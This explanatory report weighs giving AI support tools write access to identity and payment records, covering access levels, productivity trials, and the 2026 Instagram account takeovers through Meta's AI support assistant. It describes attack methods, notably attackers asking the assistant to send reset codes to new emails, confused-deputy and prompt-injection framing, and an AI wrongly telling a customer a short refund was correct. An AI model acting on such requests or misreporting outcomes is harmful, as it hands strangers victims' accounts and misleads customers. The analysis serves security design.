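# Should AI support tools be able to change identity and payment records?

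## What it means for a support tool to have write access

An AI support tool uses a language model to handle requests for help from a company's customers or employees. For years, automated support only answered questions. A customer who asked about a refund got an explanation of the policy, and a staff member issued the refund. In *When AI Agents Take Actions*, Willing (2026) reported that companies were now connecting these tools to customer account systems so that the tools could issue refunds, change account details and reset passwords. A month later, Meta (2026) launched a support assistant that could reset passwords and update profile settings on Facebook. That assistant was involved in the Instagram takeovers of the same year.

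Write access is the ability to change a system's records, as opposed to reading them. An identity system consists of the records and software that control who can enter an account, including passwords, recovery addresses, roles, and second factors, such as the code from a phone that some logins require in addition to a password. A payment system consists of the records and software that move money or determine where it goes, including refunds, credits, and payee and card details. The two systems are connected because a person who gets into an account can often spend from it.

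### How a language model acts on a record

A language model produces text and reaches a company's records through tool calls. A developer gives the model a list of operations, each with a name, a description and the values it needs. When the conversation seems to require one of them, the model writes a structured request that names the operation and fills in the values. Ordinary software runs the operation and returns the result to the model as text. The model then replies to the user or makes another request. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model "never runs anything on its own" and sees only a tool's description and result, never its code. OpenAI documents the same loop for its models, and its example tools include one that looks up a user's account details and one that issues refunds for lost orders.

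When a model changes a customer's email address, it writes a request, and a program with access to the database carries it out. A company can therefore intervene in two places. It can leave an operation off the list of those the model can request, or it can have the program test each request before running it. Such a test is called a server-side check. Ordinary code enforces it outside the model, so the model cannot override it, however persuasive the conversation.

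One of OpenAI's two examples only reads data, and the other writes it. The payment company Stripe separates these functions in its software. Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* describes a server that gives AI systems one general tool for reading data and another for creating, updating and deleting it. The server follows a shared standard for connecting models to tools, the Model Context Protocol (2026), which lets a tool's maker label it as read-only, destructive or safe to repeat. By default, an unlabeled tool is treated as one that writes, may destroy something and is unsafe to run twice. The labels are only hints, because a dishonest developer can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files, and the protocol's maintainers tell developers to rely on deterministic controls for actual guarantees.

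A support tool has write access if the key it holds permits changing records, whatever its designers intended. Willing gives the example of a tool that only needs to read a customer's balance but holds a key that also permits editing it. This tool breaks the rule of least privilege, which gives a program only the access its current task needs.

Authentication means establishing who is making a request, and authorization means deciding whether that person is entitled to what they request. A customer who has logged in is authenticated but is not authorized to receive a refund on a neighbor's order. Account recovery, which restores access for someone who can no longer log in the normal way, is difficult because the person must be authenticated without the usual proof.

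### A password reset and a 60-dollar refund

Suppose a customer has forgotten a password and the support tool can send reset links. The *Forgot Password Cheat Sheet*, from the security nonprofit OWASP, sets out the standard procedure. A careful company would have the tool start that procedure and do nothing more.

1. The customer writes "I can't get in." The model decides that this means a forgotten password and not, say, a suspended account.
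2. The model asks for the account's email address and emits a call to the reset tool. The model decides what goes into the call.
3. Code looks for a matching account. It returns the same message whether or not one exists, so that a stranger cannot use the tool to find out who is a customer.
4. If the account exists, code generates a random token that expires and works only once, and sends it to the address on file. Code decides where it goes.
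5. The model tells the customer to check that inbox. The model decides the wording.
6. The customer opens the link and picks a new password. Code decides whether the token is valid, and changes nothing on the account until it is. Then it emails the customer a notice of the change.

Code authenticates the requester in the last step by checking that they control the mailbox on file. If the model misunderstands the conversation, the worst it can do is send someone an email they didn't ask for. This holds only if the model can't change the address on file. If it can, the token goes to whatever address came out of the latest conversation, and the check proves only that the requester can read their own mail.

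Now take a customer who paid 200 dollars for an order and says that one item, a 60-dollar lamp, arrived broken.

1. The model decides that the message is a refund claim.
2. The model asks for the order number and emits a call to look it up. Code decides whether the order belongs to this customer, provided that someone wrote such a check. Intercom, the company behind a widely sold support tool named Fin, recommends one, because a user may type in a value that belongs to another customer and the model may, on rare occasions, invent one.
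3. Either the model or code decides whether the order is recent enough. If the return policy stands in the model's written instructions, the model applies it. If a developer has turned the policy into a condition, code does. Fin lets companies mix the two, with plain-language steps for most of a procedure and code for eligibility checks and date calculations.
4. The model decides whether to believe the story about the lamp, and whether it justifies the full 60 dollars.
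5. The model emits the refund call. OpenAI advises developers not to let the model fill in anything that code already knows: if the order number is on hand, the refund tool should not ask for it, and code should supply it.
6. Code at the payment processor decides whether the refund can go through. Under the rules in Stripe's *Create a refund*, the money returns to the card that paid, and the call fails if it asks for more than remains on the charge.
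7. The model reports the outcome to the customer.

Here the model decides whether the company owes anything, and a wrong decision costs money. The processor's code limits the direction and size of the loss but doesn't check whether the lamp warrants a refund. Even the size limit is loose, because Stripe permits several partial refunds on one charge until nothing is left. If the model repeats its 60-dollar call on this 200-dollar charge, the second and third calls also go through, and the customer receives 180 dollars for a 60-dollar lamp. The fourth call fails because only 20 dollars remain. If the lamp had been the whole order, the second call would have failed. A company that wants to allow only one refund per item has to write that rule itself.

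### Six levels of access

Several arrangements lie between a tool that can only talk and one that can act at its own discretion. Arguments about write access often go wrong because the two sides have different arrangements in mind. The table shows both requests under six arrangements, with illustrative figures.

| Level | Password reset | 60-dollar refund |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Answers only | Explains where to find the "forgot password" link | Explains the refund policy |
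| 2. Reads records | Sees that repeated failed logins have locked the account, and tells the customer | Sees the order and its date, and tells the customer that it qualifies |
| 3. Drafts a change for staff | Writes up the case; an employee starts the reset from their own console | Fills in the refund form; an employee corrects and submits it under their own login |
| 4. Proposes a change that a person approves | Prepares the reset; software runs it once an employee approves | Prepares the refund; software pays it once an employee approves |
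| 5. Makes changes within fixed limits | Sends a link without asking anyone, but code allows only the address on file | Pays without asking anyone, but code caps refunds at 100 dollars, one per item, to the original card |
| 6. Makes changes at its own discretion | Judges from the conversation who is asking, then sets a new password or sends the link to a new address | Judges whether to pay, how much and to which account |

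Write access begins at level 4. A tool that drafts (level 3) holds no key that can change anything, so the employee makes the change with their own. A tool that proposes (level 4) holds such a key, or triggers a program that does, but its changes require human approval, meaning that a person must confirm each one before it takes effect. An employee who approves every case without reading it produces much the same result at either level, but at level 3 the company can at least be sure that no request reaches the record unless an employee submits it.

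Companies most easily misjudge the boundary between levels 5 and 6. A limit counts as fixed in the table only if something outside the model enforces it, so an instruction to the model such as "never refund more than 100 dollars" does not qualify. A tool with a strict written policy but an unrestricted key is therefore at level 6. It moves to level 5 when a developer adds the cap to the refund program, though customers may notice no difference.

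A level describes one kind of change rather than a whole product, so a single tool can send reset links at level 5, propose refunds at level 4 and have no way to change a bank account number.

Vendors tend to present such levels as stages to move through. Dawn, in *How to advocate for Fin Procedures internally*, recommends that companies start with no connection to their systems, move to read-only access, and add refunds, cancellations and record updates later, usually "after trust is established". For an agent that manages cloud infrastructure, Microsoft similarly advises having people review the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, then letting it act alone on the patterns they consistently approve. This is a sensible way to find ordinary mistakes, but it gives weaker grounds for trust where someone may want to cheat the tool, since a month of honest requests is little evidence of how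 the tool will handle a dishonest one.

### Tools for customers and tools for employees

A tool that serves customers takes requests from anyone who can open a chat window. Intercom warns that without authentication, malicious users could use the tool to trigger actions they have no right to take. For chat on a website, it recommends a signed token showing that the user has logged in. For email and other channels, it recommends a one-time passcode or another secure check. Fin's *Stripe integration* requires either the token or an emailed passcode before a company may use it with real customers. These checks work for the lamp request but less well for the forgotten password, because a locked-out customer has no login to show, and someone who has also lost access to their email account cannot receive the passcode.

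An employer starts from a better position because it has a list of its staff, knows what each of them may do, and can tie the tool's powers to those of the person asking. ServiceNow, whose software runs the internal help desks of large organizations, does this by default. Its *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* explains that an agent normally runs with the roles of the employee who invoked it, so it can do nothing that the employee could not. A company may instead give the agent its own identity with higher privileges, and then a request can succeed even when the person making it lacks the rights to make the change directly.

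The stakes inside a company can also be higher, since one employee's account may give access to payroll or to every customer's records. And the advantage shrinks in the case that matters here, when an employee phones the help desk because they cannot log in, since the help desk doesn't know who is calling until it has some proof of identity.

### What current products can change

In late 2026, both sorts of tool can make real changes, and the companies that deploy them choose most of the limits. With Stripe connected, Fin can read a customer's payment history, make refunds and cancel subscriptions. Intercom says Fin can also update user details in outside systems, and the product is offered to game companies for account recovery. In one of the maker's examples, which is similar to the broken lamp case, Fin looks up the order in the shop's software, checks it against the return window, calculates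 a partial credit and pays it through Stripe, with no employee involved.

The same product can also operate one level lower. Perrott's *Human in the Loop approvals for Fin Procedures* describes a step where Fin pauses and shows an employee the question and any customer data it has fetched. The employee can either answer, so that Fin resumes, or take over the conversation. If nobody responds in the time allowed, Fin stops and hands the case to staff. The company has to add this step to each procedure where it wants one, along with a branch that stops the refund if the employee says no.

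A support tool that offers "password reset" may or may not be able to change a password. The August 2026 version of ServiceNow's *Password reset AI voice agent* works out which application a caller means, asks how they would like to receive the reset link, and sends it by email or text message or reads it out. Its only listed tools are a search of help articles and two routines that send the link, so it cannot set a password. A different agent, in ServiceNow's *IT Service Management AI agents*, unlocks accounts by submitting a standard request form. ServiceNow also sells a broader "AI specialist" that it says handles resets and unlocks from start to finish while respecting the customer's approval chains. The agent in *Password Reset Request*, from the smaller vendor Harmony, verifies an employee by a one-time code or a prompt on their phone, then sets a temporary password itself in the employer's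 central login system.

For payments, Stripe's server marks refunds, currency conversions, transfers between balances and payments to outside recipients as needing human confirmation. It does not mark setting up a new recipient, updating a customer's record, canceling a subscription or creating a coupon. A tool could therefore add a fraudulent payee without confirmation, and stopping the fraud would then depend on the person who confirms the payment noticing that the payee is wrong. From December 2026, Stripe also plans to have its server refuse keys that give full access to an account, in favor of keys made for AI agents or a login that the user can revoke.

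These products already treat different changes differently, so whether AI support tools should have write access has to be decided separately for each kind of change, by asking which of the six levels, if any, it belongs at. Identity changes include sending a reset link, unlocking an account, setting a password, replacing a recovery address, removing a second factor and granting a role. Payment changes include refunding the original card, issuing a credit, changing a stored card, adding a payee and sending money. Someone who opposes write access altogether would put all of these changes at level 3 or below.

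## What companies and users gain when the tool can act

A company that keeps every change at level 3 or below still gains a lot from an AI support tool, which can answer questions, find the order and fill in the refund form. The company gives up only the last step, changing the record without an employee. To measure the value of that step, researchers would have to give two groups of customers the same tool and let it change records for only one group. The best field experiments instead compare employees with and without an AI system, so they provide only indirect evidence of the last step's value.

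### Advice to employees

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) found that customer support agents with an AI assistant resolved 15 percent more issues per hour, a widely quoted measure of the productivity gain from AI in support. The study covered 5,172 agents working for a large company that sells business software. The company introduced the assistant, built on an early OpenAI model called GPT-3, in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who did not have it yet. Agents with the assistant finished each chat sooner, handled more chats at once and resolved a slightly larger share of them, which together produced the gain. Less skilled and less experienced agents resolved 30 percent more issues per hour, while the most skilled worked slightly faster but with a small drop in quality.

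This assistant could not change any record. It suggested replies, and agents could edit or ignore them and remained responsible for the conversation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that during software outages, agents who had worked with the assistant still did better than before they got it, apparently because they had learned from its suggestions. The 15 percent gain therefore came from advice to agents. It amounts to about 13 percent less labor per resolved issue (1 divided by 1.15 is 0.87), and a company can get all of it without giving the tool write access.

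The Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba ran a randomized trial of a similar assistant on its Taobao marketplace. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers four weeks in early 2024 when about half of 5,940 new support agents received AI drafts that diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a solution. Access to the drafts cut the time needed to identify the problem by 8.2 percent but shortened the whole chat by only 1.1 percent, or about six seconds of a nearly eight-minute chat.

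One reason is that agents used the drafts in only about a fifth of their chats. Another is that identifying the problem takes about 36 seconds, and much of the remaining time can pass while the agent gets approval for the solution from the seller or an internal system. Better wording doesn't shorten that delay. A tool with write access could, but only if the company replaced the approval with a rule, which would also make employees faster.

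### A tool that finishes the request itself

In August 2024, Alibaba tried an AI system that chats with customers and carries out the solution. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 302 workers who supervised this system with 345 who handled every chat themselves. The system took only standardized requests and followed the company's written procedures, which specify actions as well as replies. The paper does not list which records the system could change.

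The system finished 35 percent of its chats without an employee stepping in. Almost three-quarters of those chats were about payments, and fewer than 1 percent were about accounts. The table compares these results with those from the trial in which the AI only wrote drafts.

| | AI drafts, employee decides (Ni and colleagues) | AI handles standardized chats, employee supervises (Wang and colleagues) | Only the chats that the AI finished alone (Wang and colleagues) |
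|---|---|---|---|
| Length of chat | 1% shorter | 15% shorter | 48% shorter |
| Customer returns with the same problem | No clear change (3 days) | No clear change (7 days) | No clear change (7 days) |
| Customer rating, out of 5 | 0.04 higher | 0.41 lower | 0.86 lower |

(Wang and colleagues print the 48 percent as 64.6, but that number is a difference in logarithms.)

The right-hand column overstates the AI's performance because it includes only the chats that went well. Wang and colleagues matched each of them with an employee-handled chat that began with the same kind of problem and an equally upset customer, but they could not match on how hard the problem would turn out to be. When the AI met a problem it could not handle, which happened in 44 percent of its chats, the handover made the chat about 21 percent longer than if an employee had taken it from the start. When the monitoring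 software handed over a chat because the customer had become frustrated, the chat ran 50 percent longer, and the share of customers who came back with the same problem rose by 6 percentage points. In another respect the column understates the gain, because it measures the length of chats, and an employee who only supervises a four-minute chat does far less work than one who types for four minutes.

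The saving also depends on how many requests the company lets the AI handle. Standardized chats made up 5.8 percent of the total, and the AI finished 35 percent of them, so it handled about 2 percent of all chats on its own. Even if those chats had taken no employee time, Alibaba would have saved about 2 percent of its support work, well below the 13 percent that the software company got from advice. That comparison reflects Alibaba's cautious use of a 2024 system. Models have improved a great deal since then, and a company could now let the AI handle many more kinds of request, though neither trial can show how many of them it would finish correctly.

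The 48 percent also does not measure the value of write access, because the system talked with customers as well as taking actions for them. Some customers with a payment question need only an explanation, and a tool that could read records but not change them would have finished those chats just as fast.

### What "resolved" means

Companies that sell or use these tools often report the share of requests that the tool resolves without staff. That share depends on what they count as resolved. The strictest test is whether the record ended up right, for instance whether the customer with the broken lamp received 60 dollars exactly once. Counting every chat in which the customer stopped writing and did not ask for a person is much easier, but it includes people who gave up.

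In Wang and colleagues' data from Taobao, most of it from chats that employees handled, 43 percent of customers contacted the platform again about the same problem within seven days. Counting every closed chat as resolved would therefore greatly overstate how many problems were solved. Repeat contacts are a better measure, but they miss customers who give up or dispute the charge with a bank.

An example conversation in the paper's appendix shows how a false resolution could arise. A customer who had paid 653 for a product received a refund of only 598. After the customer sent a screenshot, the AI replied that the refund had gone through and that there was no problem with it. The customer kept asking, and an employee took over, found that the refund had left out a service fee, and returned the rest. If the customer had left after the AI's answer, a count of chats finished without staff would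 have included this one.

The same doubt applies to the low ratings for chats that the AI finished alone. Because repeat contacts did not rise in those chats, Wang and colleagues think that customers disliked how the AI communicated, not its solutions. They may be right, but customers who gave up after a wrong answer could also leave bad ratings without contacting support again, and customers rated only about one chat in six.

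### Klarna's savings and its return to hiring

The best-known company claims come from Klarna, a Swedish payments company that introduced an AI assistant in early 2024. Customer Experience Dive reported that in its first month the assistant handled two-thirds of customer service chats, or 2.3 million, and resolved them in under two minutes on average. Klarna later said that repeat issues had fallen by 25 percent. According to EMARKETER's *Klarna backtracks AI customer service plans*, the company also estimated that the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents and would add $40 million to profit in 2024.

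These are Klarna's own numbers, and they lack a control group. The fall in repeat issues compares the periods before and after launch, so the assistant would get credit for any other improvements at Klarna in those months. Neither of Alibaba's randomized trials found a clear fall in repeat contacts.

It is also uncertain how much of Klarna's saving came from changing records. Fortune (2025) quoted the technology writer Gergely Orosz, who tested the assistant in 2024 and described it as a filter in front of customer support. It recited the company's documentation and quickly passed him on to a person. If other customers had the same experience, much of Klarna's saving came from answering questions, which a tool can do without write access.

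In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant" factor in the company's decisions. He said too much focus on cost could lead to "lower quality", as CX Today's *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* recounts, and promised that customers would always be able to reach a person. Klarna began recruiting again, starting with two freelance agents by Fortune's count. It hoped that such recruits would eventually replace the few thousand support workers it hired through outside firms. The AI assistant continued to handle two-thirds of inquiries. Klarna restored access to people without withdrawing the AI, so headlines about a reversal overstate the change.

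Klarna's claims have grown since. In November 2025, Siemiatkowski said that the assistant did the work of more than 853 agents and had saved about $60 million (CXM, 2025). Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030* reports that by early 2026 he expected Klarna's whole workforce to shrink from about 3,000 to under 2,000 by 2030, mostly because the company would not replace people who left.

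Klarna's accounts allow a partial check of the 60 million dollar saving. The company spent 58 million dollars on customer service and operations in the second quarter of 2026, up from 51 million a year earlier, and 54 million in the third quarter, up from 53 million (Klarna, 2026). Because it also gained customers, its cost per active customer changed little, rising from about 46 to 48 cents in the second quarter and falling from about 46 to 44 cents in the third. An outsider cannot find the saving in these figures, but they do not disprove it, because the assistant was already in use in 2025 and the figures cover more than support.

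Other employers have also taken people back. In a survey of 2,000 US hiring managers by the staffing firm Robert Half, 32 percent said their organization had cut a role mainly because of AI or automation and later rehired for it, according to IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire*. Of those, 38 percent said the work had needed more human oversight or quality control than they expected. The survey covers every kind of job and doesn't show what share of cuts companies reversed, but it suggests that a company planning to save on support staff should budget for people to check the tool's work.

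### What customers lose by waiting

A company that moves refunds from level 3 to level 5 saves the time an employee spends on each draft. If an employee who costs the company 30 dollars an hour takes three minutes to check and submit a draft, a thousand refunds a month take 50 hours and cost 1,500 dollars, or 1.50 dollars each. The company must weigh that saving against the money it would lose if the tool paid refunds it shouldn't.

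Customers wait less when the tool can act. If a company staffs its support desk for 40 of the week's 168 hours, a request sent at a random time has a 76 percent chance of arriving when nobody is at work. The true share is lower because customers write more often during the day, but a draft that the tool prepares at midnight still waits until morning. The delay matters more for access than for money. Few people suffer because a 60-dollar refund starts nine hours later, especially as banks often take days to show a refund on a card, but an employee who can't log in during a night shift may lose the whole shift.

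The two kinds of request also differ in how common they are. On Taobao, exchanges, returns, refunds, repairs and shipping fees account for 56.5 percent of customer service chats, while Wang and colleagues put account problems at just over 1 percent. A shop that wants to save labor would therefore start with payments. An employer's help desk, by contrast, gets no refund requests but routinely handles forgotten passwords.

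Account problems are rarer in a shop, but even one can do great harm to the person who has it. In *Back in Business*, Boston 25 News reported on Amy Friend, who sells quilting patterns through an Instagram account with nearly 30,000 followers. Meta locked her out twice after accusing her of posting explicit material, which she denies. She asked the station for help, and it contacted Meta for her. A senator's office told her it had contacted Meta too. She regained the account several weeks after asking the station for help, but it is still unclear how. The Massachusetts attorney general's office confirmed that such complaints had increased, and an online petition about the lockouts gathered more than 60,000 signatures.

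Cases like this are a strong argument for faster support, and Meta promotes its assistant, which typically replies in under five seconds, partly for its speed. But speed alone would not have helped Friend. She needed someone to reconsider an accusation, so a tool that sends password reset links would have been useless to her. Meta says that people will keep a key role in appeals over disabled accounts. Locked-out users could already request a review through online forms, but they lacked a prompt decision by someone with the power to restore the account. A company can provide that by hiring more reviewers or by letting a tool reinstate accounts, so the users' suffering is not by itself a reason to choose the tool.

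### How much of this an ordinary form would deliver

A password reset doesn't need a language model, because a web page with one box for an email address can start the standard procedure. The model only helps by recognizing that "I can't get in" means the user forgot their password.

The value of the AI tool therefore depends heavily on what the company had before. Suppose 1,000 customers forget their passwords in a month, and 800 of them could find and complete a password reset form. At a company without a form, an AI tool that can send a reset link resolves 950 cases that staff would otherwise have handled. If the company had already built the form, the same tool would have resolved 150 of the 200 remaining cases. The numbers are invented, but they show how a tool can have a high resolution rate and still add little to a web page that costs almost nothing to run.

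A form can also handle much of the lamp refund. The customer logs in, picks the order, ticks the lamp and selects "arrived broken". Code checks the return window, the 100-dollar cap and whether the company has already refunded this item. Neither code nor a model can confirm from the customer's word alone that the lamp is broken, but a model can examine a photo.

In Alibaba's trials, customers went through an older chatbot before they reached an employee. It looked up their orders and offered solutions from a fixed list, much as a form would. In Ni and colleagues' trial, 2.56 million chats still reached the participating agents in four weeks, and those agents were fewer than a sixth of Taobao's official agents. So a fixed menu leaves plenty of work for employees, and the gains in both trials came on top of whatever the menu had already saved.

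Conversation helps most when customers don't know which form they need. Someone who can't log in may have forgotten a password, lost the phone that receives the login code, or had the account suspended, and a few questions are usually enough to find out which. Conversation also helps when no option on a form fits the problem, such as a refund that arrived 55 short, or when the customer is on the phone and has no screen.

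In most of these situations, the model could do its part without write access. It could work out what the customer needs and fill in the right form, and the customer, already logged in, could check the details and submit it. The form's code would then apply the same limits as it does for everyone else. This would remove the employee's three minutes and the wait until morning, which are the main gains from level 5. However, the company would have to write its refund rules as code, and the process would not work over the phone or for customers who cannot log in.

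No rule covers the remaining requests, and somebody has to judge whether a customer's story is true or an exception is fair. Employees spend a lot of time on these, so a tool that could settle them at its own discretion would save more labor per request than one that sends links. Dishonest customers also have the most to gain from lying in these requests.

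## Borrowed authority and the Instagram takeovers

Someone who wants to cheat a support desk doesn't need access to its records if they can get the support tool to use its own access for them. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone with less authority gets it to misuse its own. The name comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a mishap at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers.

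### The compiler that overwrote the bills

Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. They could ask it to save debugging notes to a file they named. Tymshare also wanted statistics on how people used the programming language, so it gave the compiler permission to write files in the compiler's own directory, which also held the billing records. One customer learned the billing file's name and entered it as the destination for the debugging notes. The compiler had permission to write there, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

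Hardy argued that the code for writing the notes was correct when Tymshare's programmers wrote it and became wrong when the company gave the compiler the extra permission. To foresee this, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. A company that connects a language model to older account software runs the same risk. A routine that sends reset links may be safe while only trained employees can run it, but become unsafe once a tool runs it with addresses that strangers type into a chat.

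Hardy rejected the obvious fix of having the compiler refuse the billing file's name, because the directory held other sensitive files and some people had good reasons to write there. He thought the problem was that the compiler held authority from both the customer and the company and could not specify which it was using. He preferred a design in which the customer gives the compiler permission to write to a file along with the file's name. The customer in the story could not have given permission to write to the billing file, because the customer did not have it.

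This remedy works for a customer who has logged in, but someone who is locked out has no permissions to give the tool. During account recovery, the tool must therefore use the company's authority to act for someone it has not yet identified.

### Stolen passwords and prompt injection

A thief who steals a password can act with the victim's authority until the company cancels the password. In a confused-deputy attack, the attacker gets a program to make the change using the program's own valid key, which the attacker never holds. Replacing that key doesn't help if the new one carries the same powers. A confused-deputy attack can also give the attacker a working password. On Instagram, attackers used a support tool's authority to set a new password and then logged in with it.

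In a prompt injection, a model follows instructions contained in material it was only meant to process. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it. David C explains that a language model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, with no built-in boundary between the recruiter's instructions and the applicant's CV. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but in David C's view models are "inherently confusable", so a company can only reduce the risk and limit the damage. The worst case to plan for is an attacker who can directly use every tool the model can call.

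Prompt injection is one way to confuse a deputy, but an attacker doesn't need it. Tymshare's customer typed a file name where the compiler expected one. Similarly, a customer can give a support tool an email address, and the model can pass it unchanged to code that fails to check whose address it is. Training the model to resist hidden instructions would not prevent this, because the message contains none.

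### From launch to shutdown

In December 2025, Meta announced in *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* that it was testing an AI support assistant, initially on Facebook, to help people recover their accounts. It also said that its systems had become better at recognizing a user's usual device and familiar locations. Meta launched the assistant more widely on March 19, 2026, promising to resolve account problems "from start to finish". Password resets were then limited to Facebook, but Meta said they would reach Instagram "in the future". It had also begun to offer the assistant on both services to people who could not log in, starting with select cases in the United States and Canada.

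In the same announcement, Meta promoted another AI system meant to catch harmful activity. Meta said that in early tests the system had prevented an account takeover by noticing a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile.

At the end of May, videos and screenshots showing how to take over Instagram accounts through the assistant spread on Telegram. According to Krebs on Security (2026), an attacker claimed someone else's account in a support chat and asked the assistant to link it to a new email address. The assistant sent a code to that address and allowed a password reset once the attacker gave it the code. The request shown in 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, the first press report, is a few polite sentences with no trick wording. Shrivastava's *Meta fixes Instagram AI support flaw that let hackers take over accounts* reports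 that TechCrunch confirmed that the address in one of the videos had received a code. Attackers also disguised their location to match the victim's, which suggests that the system gave some weight to familiar locations, as Meta had advertised.

In Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), Meta reported that a breach affected 20,225 people, began on April 17 and was discovered on May 31. That averages about 450 accounts a day for six weeks. The number is a maximum for accounts that attackers entered. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a June 5 letter to Nebraska's attorney general, explains that the company counted every reset account that lacked two-factor authentication and that an unauthorized person had likely entered, but that some of these people might have been the real owners. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, from this week in security,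 instead reported "at least" 20,225 people. The count does leave out accounts for which an attacker obtained a reset but could not get past the second factor, so the system sent more links to the wrong people than the number suggests.

Many attackers wanted short usernames, which collectors buy. The hackers behind one video said the names they had taken would resell for more than half a million dollars, according to Krebs on Security. Others defaced well-known accounts. Press reports said these included the accounts of the cosmetics chain Sephora, a senior official of the US Space Force, and the Obama White House, whose account had been dormant for years. Meta confirmed the White House account hack but disputed that the hackers had used this method, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* (2026).

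Ordinary victims also turned to the same kind of assistant for help. Daring Fireball's *Hackers Stole Instagram Accounts Simply by Asking Meta AI* (2026) describes a man with a three-letter username who woke up locked out of his account and spent a day asking Meta's AI support to return it, without success. A few days later he sent it a link to the 404 Media story, and he got the account back. A link to a news article is not evidence of who owns an account, though Meta may have verified him in some other way by then.

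Meta says that on the day it discovered the misuse, it disabled the tool, removed the faulty code and canceled every outstanding reset link the code had produced. It also required the owners of affected accounts to pass a security checkpoint. It promised to repair the check on email addresses before relaunching the tool, and it began reviewing similar recovery systems on its other services.

Meta does not appear to have announced that the Instagram tool is back. Its undated product page for the support assistant still offers password resets on Facebook and describes them as "coming soon" to Instagram, along with help for some people who cannot log in. Meta still uses AI for other support. In August 2026, it made another assistant the main way for outside software developers to get help (Lieberman, 2026, *Meta AI Developer Assistant Now Available for Developer Support*).

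### Where the accounts conflict

Early press coverage mostly described hackers using messages to get a chatbot to break the rules. Cybersecurity experts quoted in Reuters' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026) called this class of attack prompt injection. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* called it both prompt injection and a confused-deputy attack. Meta's later filings with the states differ from the early coverage on the cause and on three points of fact.

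| | Meta's filings | Other accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The tool "worked properly", but separate code did not compare the email address with the one on file | Attackers manipulated the chatbot (Reuters, The Decoder) |
| Accounts with two-factor authentication | Attackers could reset the password but not log in | Attackers bypassed the protection entirely (The Decoder); the attackers themselves said their method failed (Krebs on Security) |
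| First misuse | April 17 | Mentions on Telegram from late March (The Decoder) |
| End of misuse | May 31, the day of discovery | Emergency fix on May 29 (The Decoder); hackers said the method still worked on June 2 (The Next Web) |

Meta's claim that two-factor authentication kept attackers out is better supported than the opposing claim. The attackers said the same, although they had good reason to boast of a stronger method. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) carries a June 10 correction reporting that attackers triggered resets on protected accounts but did not get in. However, the security researcher Jane Wong, a former Meta employee, said that she lost a secondary account even though it had two-factor authentication on, according to Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked*. Attackers may have used a different method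 on that account, or Meta's letter may be incomplete.

The second factor stopped the attackers because it did not depend on the support tool. If the tool had also been able to remove a second factor for customers who had lost their phones, the attackers could have used it to bypass that protection.

The dispute over the starting date is harder to settle. Meta presumably took April 17 from its own records of resets. The March date comes from chat messages, and people can discuss a method before it works. If the method did work in late March, attackers found it within two weeks of the launch, and Meta's count may omit the earliest victims.

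The reports of an earlier fix come from a security blog, The CyberSec Guru. If they are right, Meta knew of the problem two days before the discovery date it gave the states. A partial repair on May 29 and a complete one on May 31 would explain the conflicting dates, but not the complaints that followed. Telegram users claimed that Meta had only removed a button from the app and that the system behind it still responded, which contradicts Meta's statement that it took the code out of service. Some of the later complaints may have come from people who mistook Meta's own checkpoint or reset notices for an attack.

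### Did the tool work properly?

Meta's claim that the tool worked depends on separating the software that conducts the conversation from the code that sends reset links. Users dealt with both as a single service, and that service gave strangers access to users' accounts. This report defines an AI support tool as the whole system built on the model, including the code that carries out the model's requests, so by that definition the tool failed.

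If Meta is right, nobody persuaded the model to break a rule. The model passed on the address it received, as its designers intended, and a check in other code was supposed to reject a wrong one. The plain wording of the published request fits this account, as does Meta's promised repair, which applies to that check rather than the model. But outsiders cannot verify the account, because Meta's letter includes neither the code nor the model's instructions.

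The press and Meta also describe slightly different powers. According to press reports, the assistant linked a new email address to the account and then allowed a reset. According to Meta, the assistant sent a reset link to an address that did not belong to the account. The effect on the victim was the same, but replacing a recovery address is a much greater power than sending a link to the existing one. Meta evidently meant the tool to have only the lesser power, at level 5, with code limiting where the link could go. Without that check, the tool was operating at level 6, and by Meta's dates the company took six weeks to notice.

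Brian Westnedge of the security company Red Sift told Reuters that Meta had given the model "privileged actions without privileged access controls". That criticism applies whether or not attackers manipulated the model, because a check on the address would have stopped them.

The Decoder also relayed The CyberSec Guru's claims that some attackers had beaten an automated identity check with AI-generated selfie videos, and that another method, still in circulation, involved persuading Meta AI to enter a special mode. If the second claim is true, the protection relied partly on the model's judgment in at least one place, and that judgment failed. Meta's letter mentions neither claim.

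### A web form with the same flaw

An ordinary web form can fail in the same way. GitLab, a service where programmers store and build software, let users have password reset emails sent to a secondary address, an option it added for people who had lost access to their main inbox, according to SecurityWeek's *GitLab Patches Critical Password Reset Vulnerability*. Because of a bug, the emails could go to an address that GitLab had never verified. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10, and GitLab fixed it in January 2024.

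Two-factor authentication also played a similar role in the GitLab case, which did not involve a language model. According to the security publication Duo, GitLab said that attackers could reset the passwords of users with two-factor authentication but could not take over their accounts. GCVE's *CVE-2023-7028* (2024) shows that by May of that year the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, had listed the flaw as one that attackers were using.

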